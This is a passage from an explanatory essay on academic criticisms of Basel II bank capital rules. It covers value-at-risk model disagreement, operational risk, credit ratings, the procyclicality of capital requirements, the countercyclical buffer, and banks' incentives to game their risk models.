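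The seven academics also objected to short histories. They wrote that the Committee's minimum of one year had become a maximum in practice, and that forecasts were more precise with longer periods, such as ten years. The evidence they cited was weaker than their claim. For oil prices, one of Daníelsson's models had 38% too many losses beyond VaR with 300 days of data, and only 4% too many with 2,000 days. But historical simulation got worse on the same prices, going from 17% too many to 65% too few. Daníelsson concluded that longer histories made VaR steadier, and that short ones did not make it more accurate.

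### How much the models disagree

According to *An Academic Response to Basel II*, common VaR models could give estimates that differed by a factor of five. Daníelsson had tested four methods on the prices of shares, bonds, currencies and commodities. He used each method to forecast a 99% VaR for every trading day of the 1990s, then compared the number of losses that exceeded the forecast with the number expected. The ratio of actual to expected losses ranged from 0.35 to 2.25, where 1 is perfect. Every method overstated the risk of American government bonds and understated the risk of Microsoft shares.

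Methods applied to the same data differed most for oil, where one model had a ratio of 1.64 and another 0.35, nearly a factor of five. The ratio measures how often losses exceeded VaR, and with a tail index of 4, a fivefold difference in breaches corresponds to VaR figures only about 1.5 times apart. He tested single assets with standard software, and thought a skilled risk manager could build much better models for particular cases, though not easily for a whole bank.

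Danielsson, James and colleagues (2014), in *Model Risk of Risk Models*, later measured the gap between models. They applied six common methods to the shares of large American financial firms from 1970 to 2012 and divided each day's highest VaR by its lowest. The average ratio was 2.26. The median firm's highest ratio was 7.62, and the highest for any firm was 71. So a ratio of five is too high for an ordinary day and too low for many firms' worst days. The models agree more closely in calm periods than in crises, when a supervisor most needs to know which one is right.

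The forecasts also fluctuate sharply. In late 1997, during the Asian financial crisis, one popular model put the daily VaR of Hong Kong shares at 19%, mainly because the market had risen 18% after the crash and the model treats large gains and large losses alike.

Forecasting falls in several markets at once is even harder. Daníelsson cited a 1994 study of monthly returns in which the correlation between American and German shares was 9% when both were rising and 52% when both were falling. A model that uses an average of the two correlations will understate the risk of a diversified portfolio in a crash.

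### A loss expected 2.5 times a year

Losses should exceed a 99% daily VaR on one trading day in a hundred, or about 2.5 times a year, whereas banking systems collapse once in decades, if at all. The academics saw no connection between the two kinds of event, and asked the Committee why it set capital against such ordinary losses.

This complaint left out the 1996 multiplier of three, which raised the capital requirement to about 9.5 times the one-day VaR. If daily losses are independent and have a tail index of 3, a portfolio's ten-day loss exceeds that requirement about once in 340 years, but about once in 43 years if the model reports half the true VaR. Most of the protection therefore came from the multiplier, which nobody had derived from a target for bank failures and which Daníelsson called arbitrary.

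The test that let supervisors raise the multiplier was weak. Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), the multiplier stayed at 3 if losses exceeded VaR on up to four days out of 250, rose in steps for five to nine such breaches, and reached 4 for ten or more. Because breaches are rare, a model that produces them at twice the intended rate will still show four or fewer in about 44% of years. The count also treats a loss just above VaR the same as a ruinous one.

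Officials also argued more broadly that even an imperfect model improves a bank's judgement. To use one, a bank has to collect its positions in one place, value them every day and let independent staff check the results. The Basel Committee's *Press Release on Market Risk* (1996) presented the standards for models as a way to reinforce banks' own efforts to manage risk well. Daníelsson accepted much of this. He thought models worked inside banks and in calm markets, and in *Blame the Models* (2008) he still considered them useful for frequent small losses. He objected to using them for systemic events and for setting capital requirements. If regulators wanted a minimum, he preferred a system in which banks insured one another, or a crude ratio that banks could fall below in a crisis, although the Committee was trying to get away from crude ratios.

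### A higher confidence level, and less capital

In November 2001, five months after the consultation closed, the Basel Committee's *Potential Modifications to the Committee's Proposals* raised the confidence level in the credit formula from 99.5% to 99.9%. Banks would prepare for the worst year in 1,000 instead of the worst in 200. This appeared to answer the complaint that regulators ignored extreme events. The table shows the capital for a $100 unsecured loan to a company.

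| Probability of default | January 2001 | November 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | $1.10 | $1.40 |
| 0.1% | $2.30 | $2.70 |
| 1% | $10.00 | $8.00 |
| 10% | $38.60 | $21.00 |

Capital rose for the safest borrowers and fell for most others. The Committee removed a scaling factor of about 1.56 from the January formula and raised the confidence level. For a borrower with a 1% probability of default, these two changes almost cancel out, taking the charge from $10.00 to $9.80. The rest of the fall came from a new assumption that risky borrowers default together less often than safe ones do. The Committee cited industry comments and its own research, and said it wanted to give banks a modest incentive to adopt the IRB approach.

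Nobody can check a claim about a one-in-1,000-year event against experience. A former employee of HBOS, a British bank that needed a rescue in 2008, told a parliamentary inquiry that an outside adviser had estimated that a certain event would happen once in 100,000 years. The bank thought this too optimistic and submitted a figure of once in 10,000 years. The event happened a year and a half later.

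### Stressed VaR and expected shortfall

During the crisis, banks' trading losses were far larger than the capital that the VaR rule had required. In July 2009 the Committee added a second charge, stressed VaR, for which a bank applies its model to its current portfolio but uses prices from a twelve-month period of severe stress, such as 2007 to 2008. If the bank from the earlier example, with a daily VaR of $2 million and a charge of $19 million, has a stressed VaR twice as high, its total charge is $57 million. The new charge dealt with the problem of short price histories, because the calculation always included a period of severe stress, but it was still based on a quantile of losses.

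The Committee raised the idea of replacing VaR in May 2012, proposed expected shortfall at 97.5% in October 2013, finalised the change in January 2016 and revised it in January 2019. For normally distributed returns, 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.34 standard deviations, almost the same as the 2.33 for a 99% VaR, but it is higher for portfolios with fat tails.

By then, Embrechts and colleagues had written a second response, *An Academic Response to Basel 3.5* (2014). They noted that practitioners had long brushed aside the weaknesses of VaR. They agreed that expected shortfall was better because it reflects the size of extreme losses and never rates a combined portfolio as riskier than the sum of its parts. But they saw no gain in ease of estimation, since both measures are hard to estimate at high confidence levels. Expected shortfall is also harder to backtest, since a bank can't simply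 count breaches. The final rules use expected shortfall to set capital but still use VaR breaches to test the model.

The academics had complained about unreliable forecasts and about the square-root rule, which scales a one-day loss up to ten days. The proposed reform replaced that scaling but made the forecasts less reliable. Banks would estimate ten-day losses from overlapping periods, such as days 1 to 10 and then days 2 to 11. *Model Risk of Risk Models* found that combining expected shortfall with overlapping periods tripled the disagreement between models on average, mostly because of the overlap. The final rules still use the square-root rule to extend ten-day losses to longer periods for assets that are hard to sell.

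VaR also remains in the separate charge for defaults in the trading book, where banks that use models must calculate a one-year VaR at 99.9%. Two bonds with a default probability of 0.09% each would reproduce the example above. The Committee replaced VaR for ordinary price movements, where it is usually subadditive, but kept it for defaults, where it may not be.

Countries have been slow to apply the new rules. The Committee set a deadline of January 2022, then moved it to 2023 because of the pandemic. Japan and Canada adopted the rules in 2024. The European Union has postponed them to January 2027, and Britain plans to start on the same date but will give banks' own models another year. The United States published a draft in July 2023, which banks strongly opposed, and has not yet applied the rules. As of October 2026, many of the world's largest banks therefore still calculate trading capital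 from a ten-day 99% VaR and its stressed version.

### Can banks model operational risk?

In their response, the academics argued that banks could not model operational risk and, separately, that it needed no capital. Large operational losses are rare and depend on many features of a bank's business, and some, such as the cost of a lawsuit, remain unknown for years. The academics therefore thought that even a first-class database would not give a reliable estimate of next year's risk.

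The Committee went ahead with internal models for operational risk, and by November 2001 it had introduced the advanced measurement approach. The final accord of 2004 let banks use their own models to estimate the operational loss they would exceed in only one year in 1,000. A bank needed only five years of its own loss records, or three when it first adopted the approach, along with outside data and expert judgement.

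An example from Embrechts and colleagues shows how little banks could infer from such data. Suppose a bank has eight business lines, and the annual loss in each exceeds x with a probability of 1/(1 + x)². The 99.9% VaR of one line is about 31, and the eight add up to 245. Banks usually added the figures for their lines and deducted 10% to 30% for diversification, which here gives 170 to 220. But the true VaR of the whole bank can be anything from 31 to 465, depending on how losses in the different lines are related. Banks had hardly any evidence about that because they had so few large losses.

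The range also assumes that the bank knows the risk of each line exactly. If the exponent is 1.5 instead of 2, the VaR of one line rises from 31 to 99. Real operational losses have exponents from about 5 down to below 1. Below 1, the average loss is infinite, and so is expected shortfall, the academics' preferred measure.

In March 2016 the Committee proposed abolishing the modelled approach because it was too complex and banks' results were not comparable. The final text of December 2017 replaced it with a formula based mainly on a bank's income. Countries may also adjust the charge to reflect the bank's losses over the previous ten years, but the European Union and Britain chose not to. The Committee, which had rejected the academics' first claim, thus accepted it in practice 13 years after the accord.

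### Does operational risk need capital?

The academics' second claim rested on contagion. They argued that market and credit losses hit many banks at once, while an operational loss usually hits one bank and falls on its shareholders, managers and bondholders. The failure of Barings in 1995 fits this argument well. A trader in Singapore ruined the British bank with hidden bets, the Bank of England declined to rescue it, and other banks carried on.

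They also suspected that the Committee meant the operational risk charge to replace capital that banks would save through the IRB approach, and thought it should admit this if so. They had some grounds, since the Committee set the charge as a target percentage of existing capital requirements, at first 20% and later 12%. A charge on banks alone would also favour their competitors. A bank running an almost riskless index fund would have to hold capital for operational risk, while an independent fund manager would not.

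The fines and settlements after 2008 are a harder case for the academics. JPMorgan agreed to pay $13 billion in 2013 over the sale of mortgage securities, and Bank of America agreed to almost $17 billion in 2014. Other banks paid for selling similar securities, manipulating the Libor interest rate and rigging currency markets. The Committee's definition of operational risk included legal costs like these. They hit many banks at once, because the banks had done the same things in the same years and regulators pursued them together. The Swiss regulator ordered UBS to hold 50% more capital against operational and legal risks, which the bank expected to add 28 billion francs to its risk-weighted assets.

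Nevertheless, no large bank failed because of a fine, and shareholders bore most of the cost, as the academics had predicted. Deutsche Bank came closest to failing. In September 2016 the American authorities opened negotiations with a demand for $14 billion, not far below the bank's market value. Its shares fell to a record low as some clients moved money away, and investors across Europe grew worried. The two sides settled for $7.2 billion in December.

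The claim that operational risk needs no capital was therefore too strong. It is true of a rogue trader at a medium-sized bank, but not of industry-wide misconduct or of operational losses at a very large bank. Capital may still be the wrong remedy, because a charge based on income rises with a bank's size and does little to discourage misconduct.

### Credit ratings

The academics also objected to the use of credit ratings in the standardised approach. The rating agencies contradicted one another and were slow to change their grades. Coverage was uneven, with ratings for 94% of the companies in the American S&P 500 but 53% of those in Germany's DAX 30. Because unrated companies had a lower risk weight than companies with the worst grades, a weak company could do better by having no rating. The final accord kept this feature.

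The crisis justified the academics' distrust of ratings, but the ratings that failed worst were of mortgage securities, and the response had discussed only those of companies and governments. Agencies rated many mortgage securities AAA, then downgraded large numbers of them in 2007 and 2008. The response's complaint that nobody regulated the agencies held up better. The European Union began to regulate them in 2009, and in 2010 the United States ordered its regulators to remove references to ratings from their rules.

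The Basel Committee found ratings harder to give up. In December 2014 it proposed replacing them in the standardised approach with simple measures such as a company's revenue and debt. Respondents objected that these measured risk poorly, and a year later the Committee brought ratings back and required banks to make their own checks too. Countries that forbid the use of ratings use a separate method.

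## Procyclicality

The fifth argument in the academic response was that the Committee's draft would make capital requirements more procyclical, looser in booms and tighter in downturns. The word causes some confusion, because such requirements move in the opposite direction to the economy. *The New Basel Capital Accord and the Cyclical Behaviour of Bank Capital*, a Bank of Canada paper, therefore calls them countercyclical but raises concerns about their procyclical effect on lending. Both terms are correct, because requirements that move against the economy amplify its swings.

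### From the business cycle to lending

The argument is that banks' estimates of risk rise in a recession, which raises the amount of capital they must have. Banks that are short of capital then lend less, which deepens the recession. The reverse happens in a boom, though in either case any step can fail to occur.

Whether measured risk follows the cycle depends on how banks rate their borrowers. A point-in-time rating describes the chance of default in current conditions, so a hotel company's rating gets worse when bookings fall. A through-the-cycle rating already allows for an ordinary recession and should change only if the company does worse than such a recession would explain. Rating agencies say they rate through the cycle, but Taylor and Goodhart (2004), in *Procyclicality and volatility in the financial system*, cite research showing that agencies seldom change a rating and tend to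 overreact to current conditions when they do. Most banks used something closer to point-in-time ratings. Under the final accord, banks were to consider a full range of economic conditions and estimate probabilities of default (PDs) from at least five years of data. Even so, if many borrowers move to worse grades in a recession, required capital rises although each grade's PD stays the same.

Under the IRB approach, required capital rises and falls automatically with a loan's estimated probability of default. The effect is weaker if the bank replaces risky loans with safer ones, or if its supervisor uses Pillar 2 to ask for extra capital in good times. It can be stronger under the advanced version, where banks estimate their own losses, because those estimates may reflect the lower recoveries that most studies find in recessions.

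Changes in required capital affect lending only if banks cannot easily raise new capital and are either close to their requirement or insist on staying a certain distance above it. The change in lending then matters to the economy only if borrowers cannot find the money elsewhere. Large companies can sell bonds, but many small firms depend on a bank that knows them. Lending also falls in any recession because fewer firms want to borrow, so a fall in lending does not show that capital rules caused it.

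### A book of 1,000 under two curves

The charges the Basel Committee published for its January and November 2001 formulas show how much the second link could matter. Suppose a bank has 80 of capital and 1,000 of unsecured company loans, and a recession raises their average PD from 0.5% to 2%.

| Rule | Capital required at a PD of 0.5% | Capital required at a PD of 2% | Loans that 80 of capital can support at a PD of 2% |
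|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 accord | 80 | 80 | 1,000 |
| January 2001 curve | 64 | 154 | 519 |
| November 2001 curve | 59 | 103 | 777 |

Under the 1988 rule the requirement does not change. Under the January curve it rises by 141%, and the bank must either raise 74 of new capital, almost as much as it already has, or shed nearly half its loans. Under the November curve it rises by 75%, and the bank must raise 23 or shed more than a fifth of its loans. While the PD is 0.5%, 80 of capital can support 1,250 of loans under the January curve and 1,356 under the November one, so a bank that lends up to its limit in good times faces a larger shortfall when the PD rises.

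The example is harsh because it assumes that the whole book becomes four times as risky and that the bank has no profits to rebuild its capital. It leaves out losses on defaulted loans, which would reduce the 80.

The curves are steepest for safe borrowers. On the November curve, a rise in the PD from 0.25% to 1.25% adds 4.4 to the capital required for a loan of 100, while a rise from 4% to 5% adds only 1.4. A bank with high-quality borrowers therefore has a capital requirement that is low on average but varies a lot.

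The flattening also applied only to company loans, not to mortgages. For 1,000 of mortgages, the same rise in PD increased required capital from 32 to 83 on the January curve and from 34 to 88 on the November curve, a factor of 2.6 in both cases.

### Estimates before the crisis

Several economists applied the new rules to old data to estimate how much banks' measured risk would change. Charles Goodhart, who had signed the academic response, did this with Miguel Segoviano in *Basel and Procyclicality* (2004). They constructed a typical bank with 1,000 equal loans for each of three countries. They kept the quality of new loans constant by replacing every failed loan with a similar one, and calculated the capital requirement in each period. For the United States they used Moody's ratings of corporate bonds from 1982 to 2003. For Norway and Mexico they used data on company loans from the central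 bank and the bank regulator.

In the American case, the IRB requirement rose from 8.7% of loans in 1988 to 11.7% in 1990, then fell to 5.4% by 1994. Under the standardised approach, the requirement for the same loans stayed between 8.1% and 10.0% for all 22 years. Goodhart, Hofmann and Segoviano used these results in *Bank Regulation and Macroeconomic Fluctuations* (2006, first appeared in 2004) to argue that Basel II could make the regulatory system considerably more procyclical.

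The peaks in the capital requirement match recessions less closely than Goodhart and Segoviano's summary suggests. The American peak coincided with the recession of 1990 to 1991, but Norway's requirement peaked in 1995 and Mexico's in December 1996, when both economies were already growing again. Goodhart and Segoviano counted these as recession years. The Norwegian and Mexican results are good evidence that the requirement would swing widely, but weaker evidence that it would tighten at the worst moment. However, a high requirement can also hold back a recovery.

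In *Cyclical implications of the Basel II capital standards* (2004), the economists Anil Kashyap of the University of Chicago and Jeremy Stein of Harvard simulated the slowdown between December 1998 and December 2002. They took probabilities of default (PDs) from Standard & Poor's ratings and from the consulting firm KMV's model, which estimates how close a company is to default from its debts and share price. Required capital rose by 30% to 45% with the ratings, and by 70% to 90% with the KMV model for investment-grade companies, meaning those with relatively good ratings. Kashyap and Stein had done the original research as consultants to Deutsche Bank. They said they were looking for a plausible range, not a single best estimate.

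Taylor and Goodhart reprinted Kashyap and Stein's table of other researchers' results. The most striking came from John Jordan, Joe Peek and Eric Rosengren, who studied American loans of more than $20 million.

| Study | Loans and period | Source of the PDs | Rise in required capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodhart and Segoviano | United States, 1988 to 1990 | Moody's ratings | 35% |
| Goodhart and Segoviano | Norway, 1993 to 1995 | Central bank data | 48% |
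| Goodhart and Segoviano | Mexico, March 1995 to December 1996 | Regulator's data | 75% |
| Kashyap and Stein | Several regions, 1998 to 2002 | Standard & Poor's ratings | 30% to 45% |
| Kashyap and Stein | Investment grade, 1998 to 2002 | KMV model | 70% to 90% |
| Jordan, Peek and Rosengren | United States, 1996 to 2001 | Standard & Poor's ratings | 20% |
| Jordan, Peek and Rosengren | United States, 1996 to 2001 | KMV model | 280% |

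The range is very wide, and much of it comes from the rating method. A bank that took its PDs from share prices could face a capital requirement several times as volatile as that of a bank that used agency ratings, even if the two had lent to the same companies.

By contrast, the Federal Reserve Board economists Carpenter, Whitesell and Zakrajšek (2001) found no evidence of substantial extra cyclicality. In *Capital Requirements, Business Loans, and Business Cycles*, they combined Moody's ratings from 1970 to 2000 with surveys of how risky American banks' business loans were. But they tested only the standardised approach, and said that a lack of historical data made the IRB approach hard to evaluate.

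Their result arises because a company can fall from BBB+ to BB− under the standardised approach without any change in its risk weight, so many downgrades have no effect on capital. In an average quarter, only about 1.5% of the companies in each of the two safest risk-weight categories moved down to the next. Goodhart and Segoviano's figures for the standardised approach in the United States were similarly flat. The two papers therefore agree on the standardised approach, and neither contradicts the view that IRB requirements would swing. Regulators could not use the Federal Reserve paper to defend IRB, which the largest banks were expected to choose.

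### Do banks find safer borrowers in a recession?

Michael Gordy and Bradley Howells, also of the Federal Reserve Board, posed the most serious challenge to the large estimates. Most simulations assumed a passive portfolio, in which the bank replaces old loans with new ones of the same quality. Gordy and Howells thought banks would lend more selectively in a recession. With a passive portfolio, their simulated capital requirement averaged 8.8% and its volatility was about a quarter of that average. When the bank moved towards safer borrowers in bad times, the average fell to 5.9% and the volatility to about a tenth of the average. The European Central Bank (2009) later said that the extent of cyclicality in such simulations depends on the assumption about how banks replace loans, the "re-investment rule".

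Goodhart and Segoviano doubted that a whole banking system could shift its lending toward good borrowers in a recession, when they are scarce. Gordy replied at a conference in May 2004 that large American companies borrow from markets in good times and return to their banks when markets become difficult. That is plausible for the United States, but less so for countries where companies always depend on banks.

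However, a bank's requirement may stay steady because the bank has stopped lending to risky firms, which then lose their credit in the recession, as the critics feared. A stable requirement may therefore mean that the third link is working, not that the second has failed.

Taylor and Goodhart raised a broader objection to all the simulations, including Goodhart's. Banks' behavior depends partly on the rules they face, so data from before Basel II may be of little use in predicting how they would behave under it. For example, they could learn to keep more spare capital.

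### Spare capital

The main dispute about the third link was whether spare capital would absorb the swings. Most large banks had plenty. Between 1998 and 2002, British banks held on average 50% more capital than their regulator required, and a study found that between 1982 and 2000 capital standards did not constrain any of the 100 largest American banks. In a survey of 13 major British banks, nine said that the cost of raising capital was their main reason for keeping a cushion. Such a cushion should let a bank absorb a rise in its capital requirement.

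But banks did not treat the cushion as capital to use up. In the same British data, a bank's actual capital ratio moved by about half of any change in its individual requirement in the short term, and it responded more to increases than to cuts. The economist Craig Furfine fitted a model to American banks and calculated that raising the requirement by one percentage point would immediately reduce loan growth by 5.5%. Spanish banks let their cushions shrink in booms.

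Kashyap and Stein added a theoretical reason to doubt that a bank's capital cushion would be enough in a severe recession. A sensible bank chooses its cushion for the future it expects, and a severe recession is almost by definition worse than expected. They compared the bank to someone who saves prudently but still has to spend less after a serious illness.

The best evidence from before Basel II came from the American recession of 1990 to 1991, when banks were adapting to Basel I. Goodhart and colleagues noted that the average capital ratio rose from 9.5% in 1990 to more than 13% in 1993, partly because banks reduced their risky assets. Bank lending shrank, which had not happened in the recessions of 1974 to 1975 or 1980 to 1982. Peek and Rosengren found that the New England banks that lost the most capital cut their lending the most. Goodhart and colleagues admitted that nobody had conclusively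 separated the effect of the new rules from that of weak demand.

### Greenspan and Goodhart, May 2002

Supporters of Basel II also replied that better risk management would make lending steadier. Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve, made this case at a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago conference on 10 May 2002.

Greenspan (2002), in *Cyclicality and Banking Regulation*, blamed the lending cycle mainly on human psychology and the difficulty of predicting the future. Lending had been volatile in the United States before the First World War, when there was little regulation. In a boom, optimism spreads, and a bank that refuses to join in loses its customers. Its risk managers may have doubts but no numbers to support them, so the loan officers win the argument. When the economy turns, everyone becomes cautious at once. Greenspan thought that formal risk models would give the risk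 managers evidence and authority, so that banks would price risk properly in good times and have less to regret later. Better risk management, he said, "will tend to flatten cyclical lending patterns".

He conceded the critics' point about the second link, since minimum capital could swing with the economy as banks changed their ratings. He answered that banks would recognise losses earlier, that supervisors would use Pillar 2 to make banks build up capital during expansions, and that the Basel negotiators were still adjusting the formula. He also listed the models' weaknesses, including short data histories and a reliance on past relationships.

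According to the Chicago Fed's *Financial Market and Regulatory Behavior Over the Business Cycle* (2002), Goodhart said on a panel at the same conference that there was no evidence that making each bank more sensitive to its own risk would reduce procyclicality, and called the idea "just wishful thinking".

The disagreement is about what a model shows during a boom. Greenspan himself observed that supervisors find it hard to urge restraint in an expansion because the figures do not support them until it is too late. Models that rely on recent figures have the same problem, since they show low risk just when risk managers need a warning. Greenspan's argument works if the data reach back to the last recession and the bank gives those years proper weight, but the Committee was then willing to accept as little as two years of data at the start. On the other hand, Goodhart offered no evidence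 that risk models made lending worse, and a bank with no records at all could hardly judge risk better.

Goodhart proposed that banks should need more capital when their lending grows faster. The requirement would tighten when profits were high and relax in a slump. Sean Ryan, a financial analyst on the panel, said that countercyclical regulation appealed in theory but "simply doesn't work in practice". Goodhart partly shared his doubts, since he thought nobody could reliably predict the turning points of the economy. He therefore preferred growth rates, which a regulator can calculate without knowing where the economy is in its cycle.

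### The Committee's reply

Two months later the Basel Committee (2002) responded to concerns about cyclicality. It pointed to the flatter curve for company loans, which it had originally justified on other grounds, and to guidance that would encourage banks to rate borrowers with the whole cycle in mind. It also decided to require each bank using the IRB approach to design and run a "meaningfully conservative" stress test, to estimate how far its capital requirement could rise in bad conditions. Supervisors would use the results to check that the bank had enough spare capital.

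In its *Overview Paper for the Impact Study* (October 2002), the Basel Committee accepted that capital ratios would probably fluctuate more than under the old rules. It saw "nothing inherently problematic" in this, provided that banks expected it and planned for it. It argued that banks that paid more attention to risk would avoid some problems and deal with others sooner. The Committee considered its approach far better than giving up on risk-sensitive requirements or trying to "hard-wire" how much requirements should vary over the cycle, which would "doubtless prove an impossible task".

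In the example above, the flatter curve cut the rise in required capital from 90 to 44. The stress test was a weaker remedy. The final accord of 2004 suggested two consecutive quarters of zero growth as a suitable scenario, for example, whereas German output fell by more than 5% in 2009. Taylor and Goodhart pointed out that a fixed scenario can also be misleading, because a 30% fall in house prices may be too mild a test after a long boom and too severe once prices have already dropped. Goodhart and colleagues also noted that supervisors could demand more than the Pillar 1 minimum in a boom but could not go below it in a recession, and that a country that demanded more than others put its own banks at a disadvantage.

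The Committee also left out an option between its two alternatives, which was to keep the risk-sensitive formula but let a regulator change its overall level. Kashyap and Stein proposed this in 2004, arguing that a regulator should care about good loans that banks fail to make as well as about bank failures. When capital is scarce, the regulator should accept a somewhat higher risk of failure to keep loans flowing. They therefore called for several capital curves, one for each state of the economy. Safe loans would always need less capital than risky ones, but all charges would fall in a recession. As an illustration, they suggested a confidence level of 99.9% in good times and 99.5% in bad times.

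With the lower confidence level in the November 2001 formula, the book of 1,000 would need 74 of capital instead of 103 at a PD of 2%, so a bank with 80 could keep all its loans. But the bank would be prepared only for the worst year in 200 rather than the worst in 1,000. Somebody would also have to decide when the recession had begun.

Spain already had the kind of formula that the Committee thought impossible, though it applied to provisions, the money that banks set aside from profits for loan losses. From 2000 the Bank of Spain made banks set aside more than they needed while losses were low and use the surplus when losses rose. Gabriel Jiménez, Steven Ongena and colleagues later compared banks that the rule had affected differently, and found that a bank with one percentage point more of these reserves supplied about nine percentage points more credit to firms in the crisis. The reserves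 were far too small for the property crash that followed, and in 2012 Spain had to borrow about €41 billion from the euro area's rescue fund to support its banks. Even so, the fixed rule was feasible and kept some lending going.

### German loans after Lehman

Basel II took effect in Germany in 2007, shortly before Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Paul Wachtel used this as a natural experiment in a 2016 paper in the *Journal of Finance*. German banks had moved their loans to the IRB approach in stages, so a single bank could have some loans whose capital charge depended on the PD and others whose charge was fixed. Many companies also borrowed from several banks. The economists could therefore compare loans to the same company, which largely removes the problem of weak demand, because a company's wish to borrow less should have affected all its loans.

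After the shock, the capital charge on IRB loans rose by about half a percentage point. Banks reduced these loans by 2.1 to 3.9 percentage points more than loans with a fixed charge. The effect on firms' total borrowing was even stronger, so firms did not make up the difference elsewhere.

This is the strongest evidence for the academics' fifth argument, because it covers all three links with real loans. It also suggests that the second link was weaker than the simulations implied, since half a percentage point is much less than the three points that Goodhart and Segoviano had estimated for the United States between 1988 and 1990. Even so, banks reacted strongly to this small change. The comparison shows that banks cut one kind of loan more than another, but not how much they would have lent in total without Basel II. Fire sales in markets and the loss of banks' own funding were also reducing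 credit at the time.

Using French loan data, Henri Fraisse, Mathias Lé and David Thesmar found that banks lent less to a firm when their own model gave it a higher capital charge than other banks' models did. Their study covers the change from Basel I to Basel II and does not depend on a crisis, so the German result is unlikely to be peculiar to late 2008.

### The countercyclical buffer

In December 2010 the Basel Committee responded to the crisis by publishing Basel III, which included a countercyclical capital buffer. National authorities can require banks to hold extra shareholders' equity of up to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets when credit is growing too fast, and can remove the requirement when conditions worsen. Banks normally get up to a year's notice of an increase, while a cut takes effect at once. A bank that does not meet the full buffer may keep operating but must limit its dividends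 and bonuses.

The design addresses both difficulties that Goodhart and colleagues had described. The buffer sits above the minimum, so an authority can release it without breaking the international rules. If Britain raises its rate, foreign banks must also apply it to their British loans, so British banks do not lose business to them.

The Committee also published a formula as a guide, which compares the ratio of private credit to GDP with its long-term trend. The buffer is zero when the ratio is no more than 2 percentage points above trend, then rises in a straight line to a maximum of 2.5% at 10 points above. A country 6 points above trend would have a buffer of 1.25%. The formula is not binding. The Committee had rejected an automatic adjustment as impossible in 2002, and in 2010 it still left the decision to the judgement of national authorities.

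Its caution about formulas had some basis. Rafael Repullo and Jesús Saurina calculated in 2011 that applying the guide mechanically would tend to raise capital requirements when GDP growth was low and reduce them when it was high, because debt keeps rising relative to income after a boom ends. In Britain, the boom before 2008 had inflated the trend, and the ratio of credit to GDP stayed far below it. The guide therefore indicated a buffer of zero for years, but the Bank of England set a positive rate.

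The buffer is also small relative to the swings it has to offset. Under the November 2001 curve, and ignoring Basel III's other requirements, the bank with 1,000 of loans needs 59 of capital at a PD of 0.5%, and a full buffer adds 18, for a total of 77. If the PD rises to 2% and regulators release the buffer, the bank needs 103. The requirement rises by 26, compared with 44 without a buffer, so even at its maximum rate the buffer absorbs only about two fifths of the increase.

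### The buffer in the pandemic

The first large test of the countercyclical capital buffer came in March 2020. Many countries, including the United States, Japan, Italy and Spain, had left their rate at zero and so had nothing to release. Sweden and Hong Kong cut their rates. The Bank of England cut its rate from 1% to zero on 11 March and estimated that this would support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses.

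Lending to companies held up during the pandemic, but government guarantees and emergency loans explain much of that. They also kept defaults low, so banks never faced the jump in measured risk that critics of Basel II had described. The pandemic is therefore a poor test of whether the buffer can offset a swing in IRB requirements.

The pandemic was a better test of whether banks use their buffers. They mostly avoided doing so, which made the buffers work much like a higher minimum requirement. Cyril Couaillier and colleagues at the European Central Bank found in euro-area loan-level data that banks with little room above their combined buffers lent less than other banks to the same kinds of borrower, even after allowing for government support. Firms that depended on these banks reduced their staff. Jose Berrospide, Arun Gupta and Matthew Seay of the Federal Reserve Board found a similar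 pattern in the United States, where banks close to their buffers cut lending commitments to small and medium-sized firms by about 1.4% more per quarter than other banks did.

This strengthens the case for buffers that an authority can formally remove, since a bank need not worry about falling below a requirement that has been lifted. In October 2022 the Basel Committee said it saw benefits in a positive countercyclical buffer rate even when credit growth is neither high nor low, so that authorities have a buffer to release when a shock comes from outside the financial system. Countries may choose whether to do this. Britain aims for 2% in normal times and reached that rate in July 2023.

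## Model gaming and the supervisors' ability to detect it

The academics' arguments about endogenous risk, VaR and the business cycle would hold even if every bank measured its risks as well as it could. But when a bank's own risk estimates determine its capital requirement, the bank gains from estimating low. The 2001 response described some forms of this gaming, but not the one economists have since studied most closely.

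### Four reasons for a low estimate

A bank's measured risk can be lower than its actual risk for four reasons.

| Reason | Example | Sign that a supervisor can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The bank's data come from calm years | Mistakes in both directions, whether or not the bank is short of capital |
| Choosing the kinder of two defensible models | Two methods fit the data equally well, and the bank uses the one with the lower figure | Mistakes mostly on the low side, and larger where they save more capital |
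| Reporting estimates the bank does not believe | The bank prices a loan for a 1% probability of default (PD) and reports 0.5% | Interest rates that predict defaults better than the reported figures do |
| Reshaping positions | The bank sells options that lose money only in extreme markets | Rare losses far larger than the measure |

A supervisor who sees only one low figure can't tell honest error from gaming. Banks can also easily find defensible models. VoxEU's *When risk models hallucinate* explains that nobody can measure risk directly, the way a thermometer measures temperature, so there is no limit to the number of models that give different figures for the same portfolio. The VaR methods that Danielsson, James and colleagues compared differed by a factor of more than two on average, so a bank that used the lowest figure would need less than half the capital of a bank that used the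 highest, and both could defend their choice.

### What the academics raised in 2001

Daníelsson and colleagues described how a bank could use options to move risk beyond the quantile that VaR measures. They called this a loophole for legitimate actions, because the bank breaks no rule.

They found two more ways to game the standardised approach. Rating agencies often disagreed, so banks had a reason to go "rating shopping" and use whichever agency was most generous. Moody's had also begun to sell confidential predictions of a company's rating, so a risky company could find out in advance whether it would be better off unrated.

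Banks could also game the rules through arbitrage between types of borrower. In the 2001 draft, a $100 loan to a government rated A needed $1.60 of capital, while the same loan to a company with the same rating needed $4.00. The academics asked why the requirements differed if the ratings meant the same thing, and predicted that banks would exploit the difference.

The academics also complained that the Committee had not considered how banks would react to the rules, and doubted that supervisors could keep up. Banks had hired teams of statisticians, and credit risk models were far more complex than market risk models. The academics thought regulators in large rich countries might manage to train enough staff, but that those in poorer countries probably would not.

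The response did not discuss banks deliberately underreporting PDs. It mentioned the incentive to report truthfully only in passing, in relation to banks reporting their trading positions to a regulator. The omission is surprising because the PD was the main number that banks would supply under the IRB approach.

Daníelsson and other co-authors studied a different reaction in 2002. In their model, a bank's board hires a risk manager and chooses between a fine and a coarse system for monitoring risk. Without regulation, the board prefers the fine system if it is cheap enough. Daníelsson reported in 2003 that with regulation the board may prefer the coarse one, so capital rules can make a bank's risk management worse. The largest banks nevertheless chose the finer IRB approach, for which the Committee had set slightly lower capital requirements.

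### An option that VaR does not register

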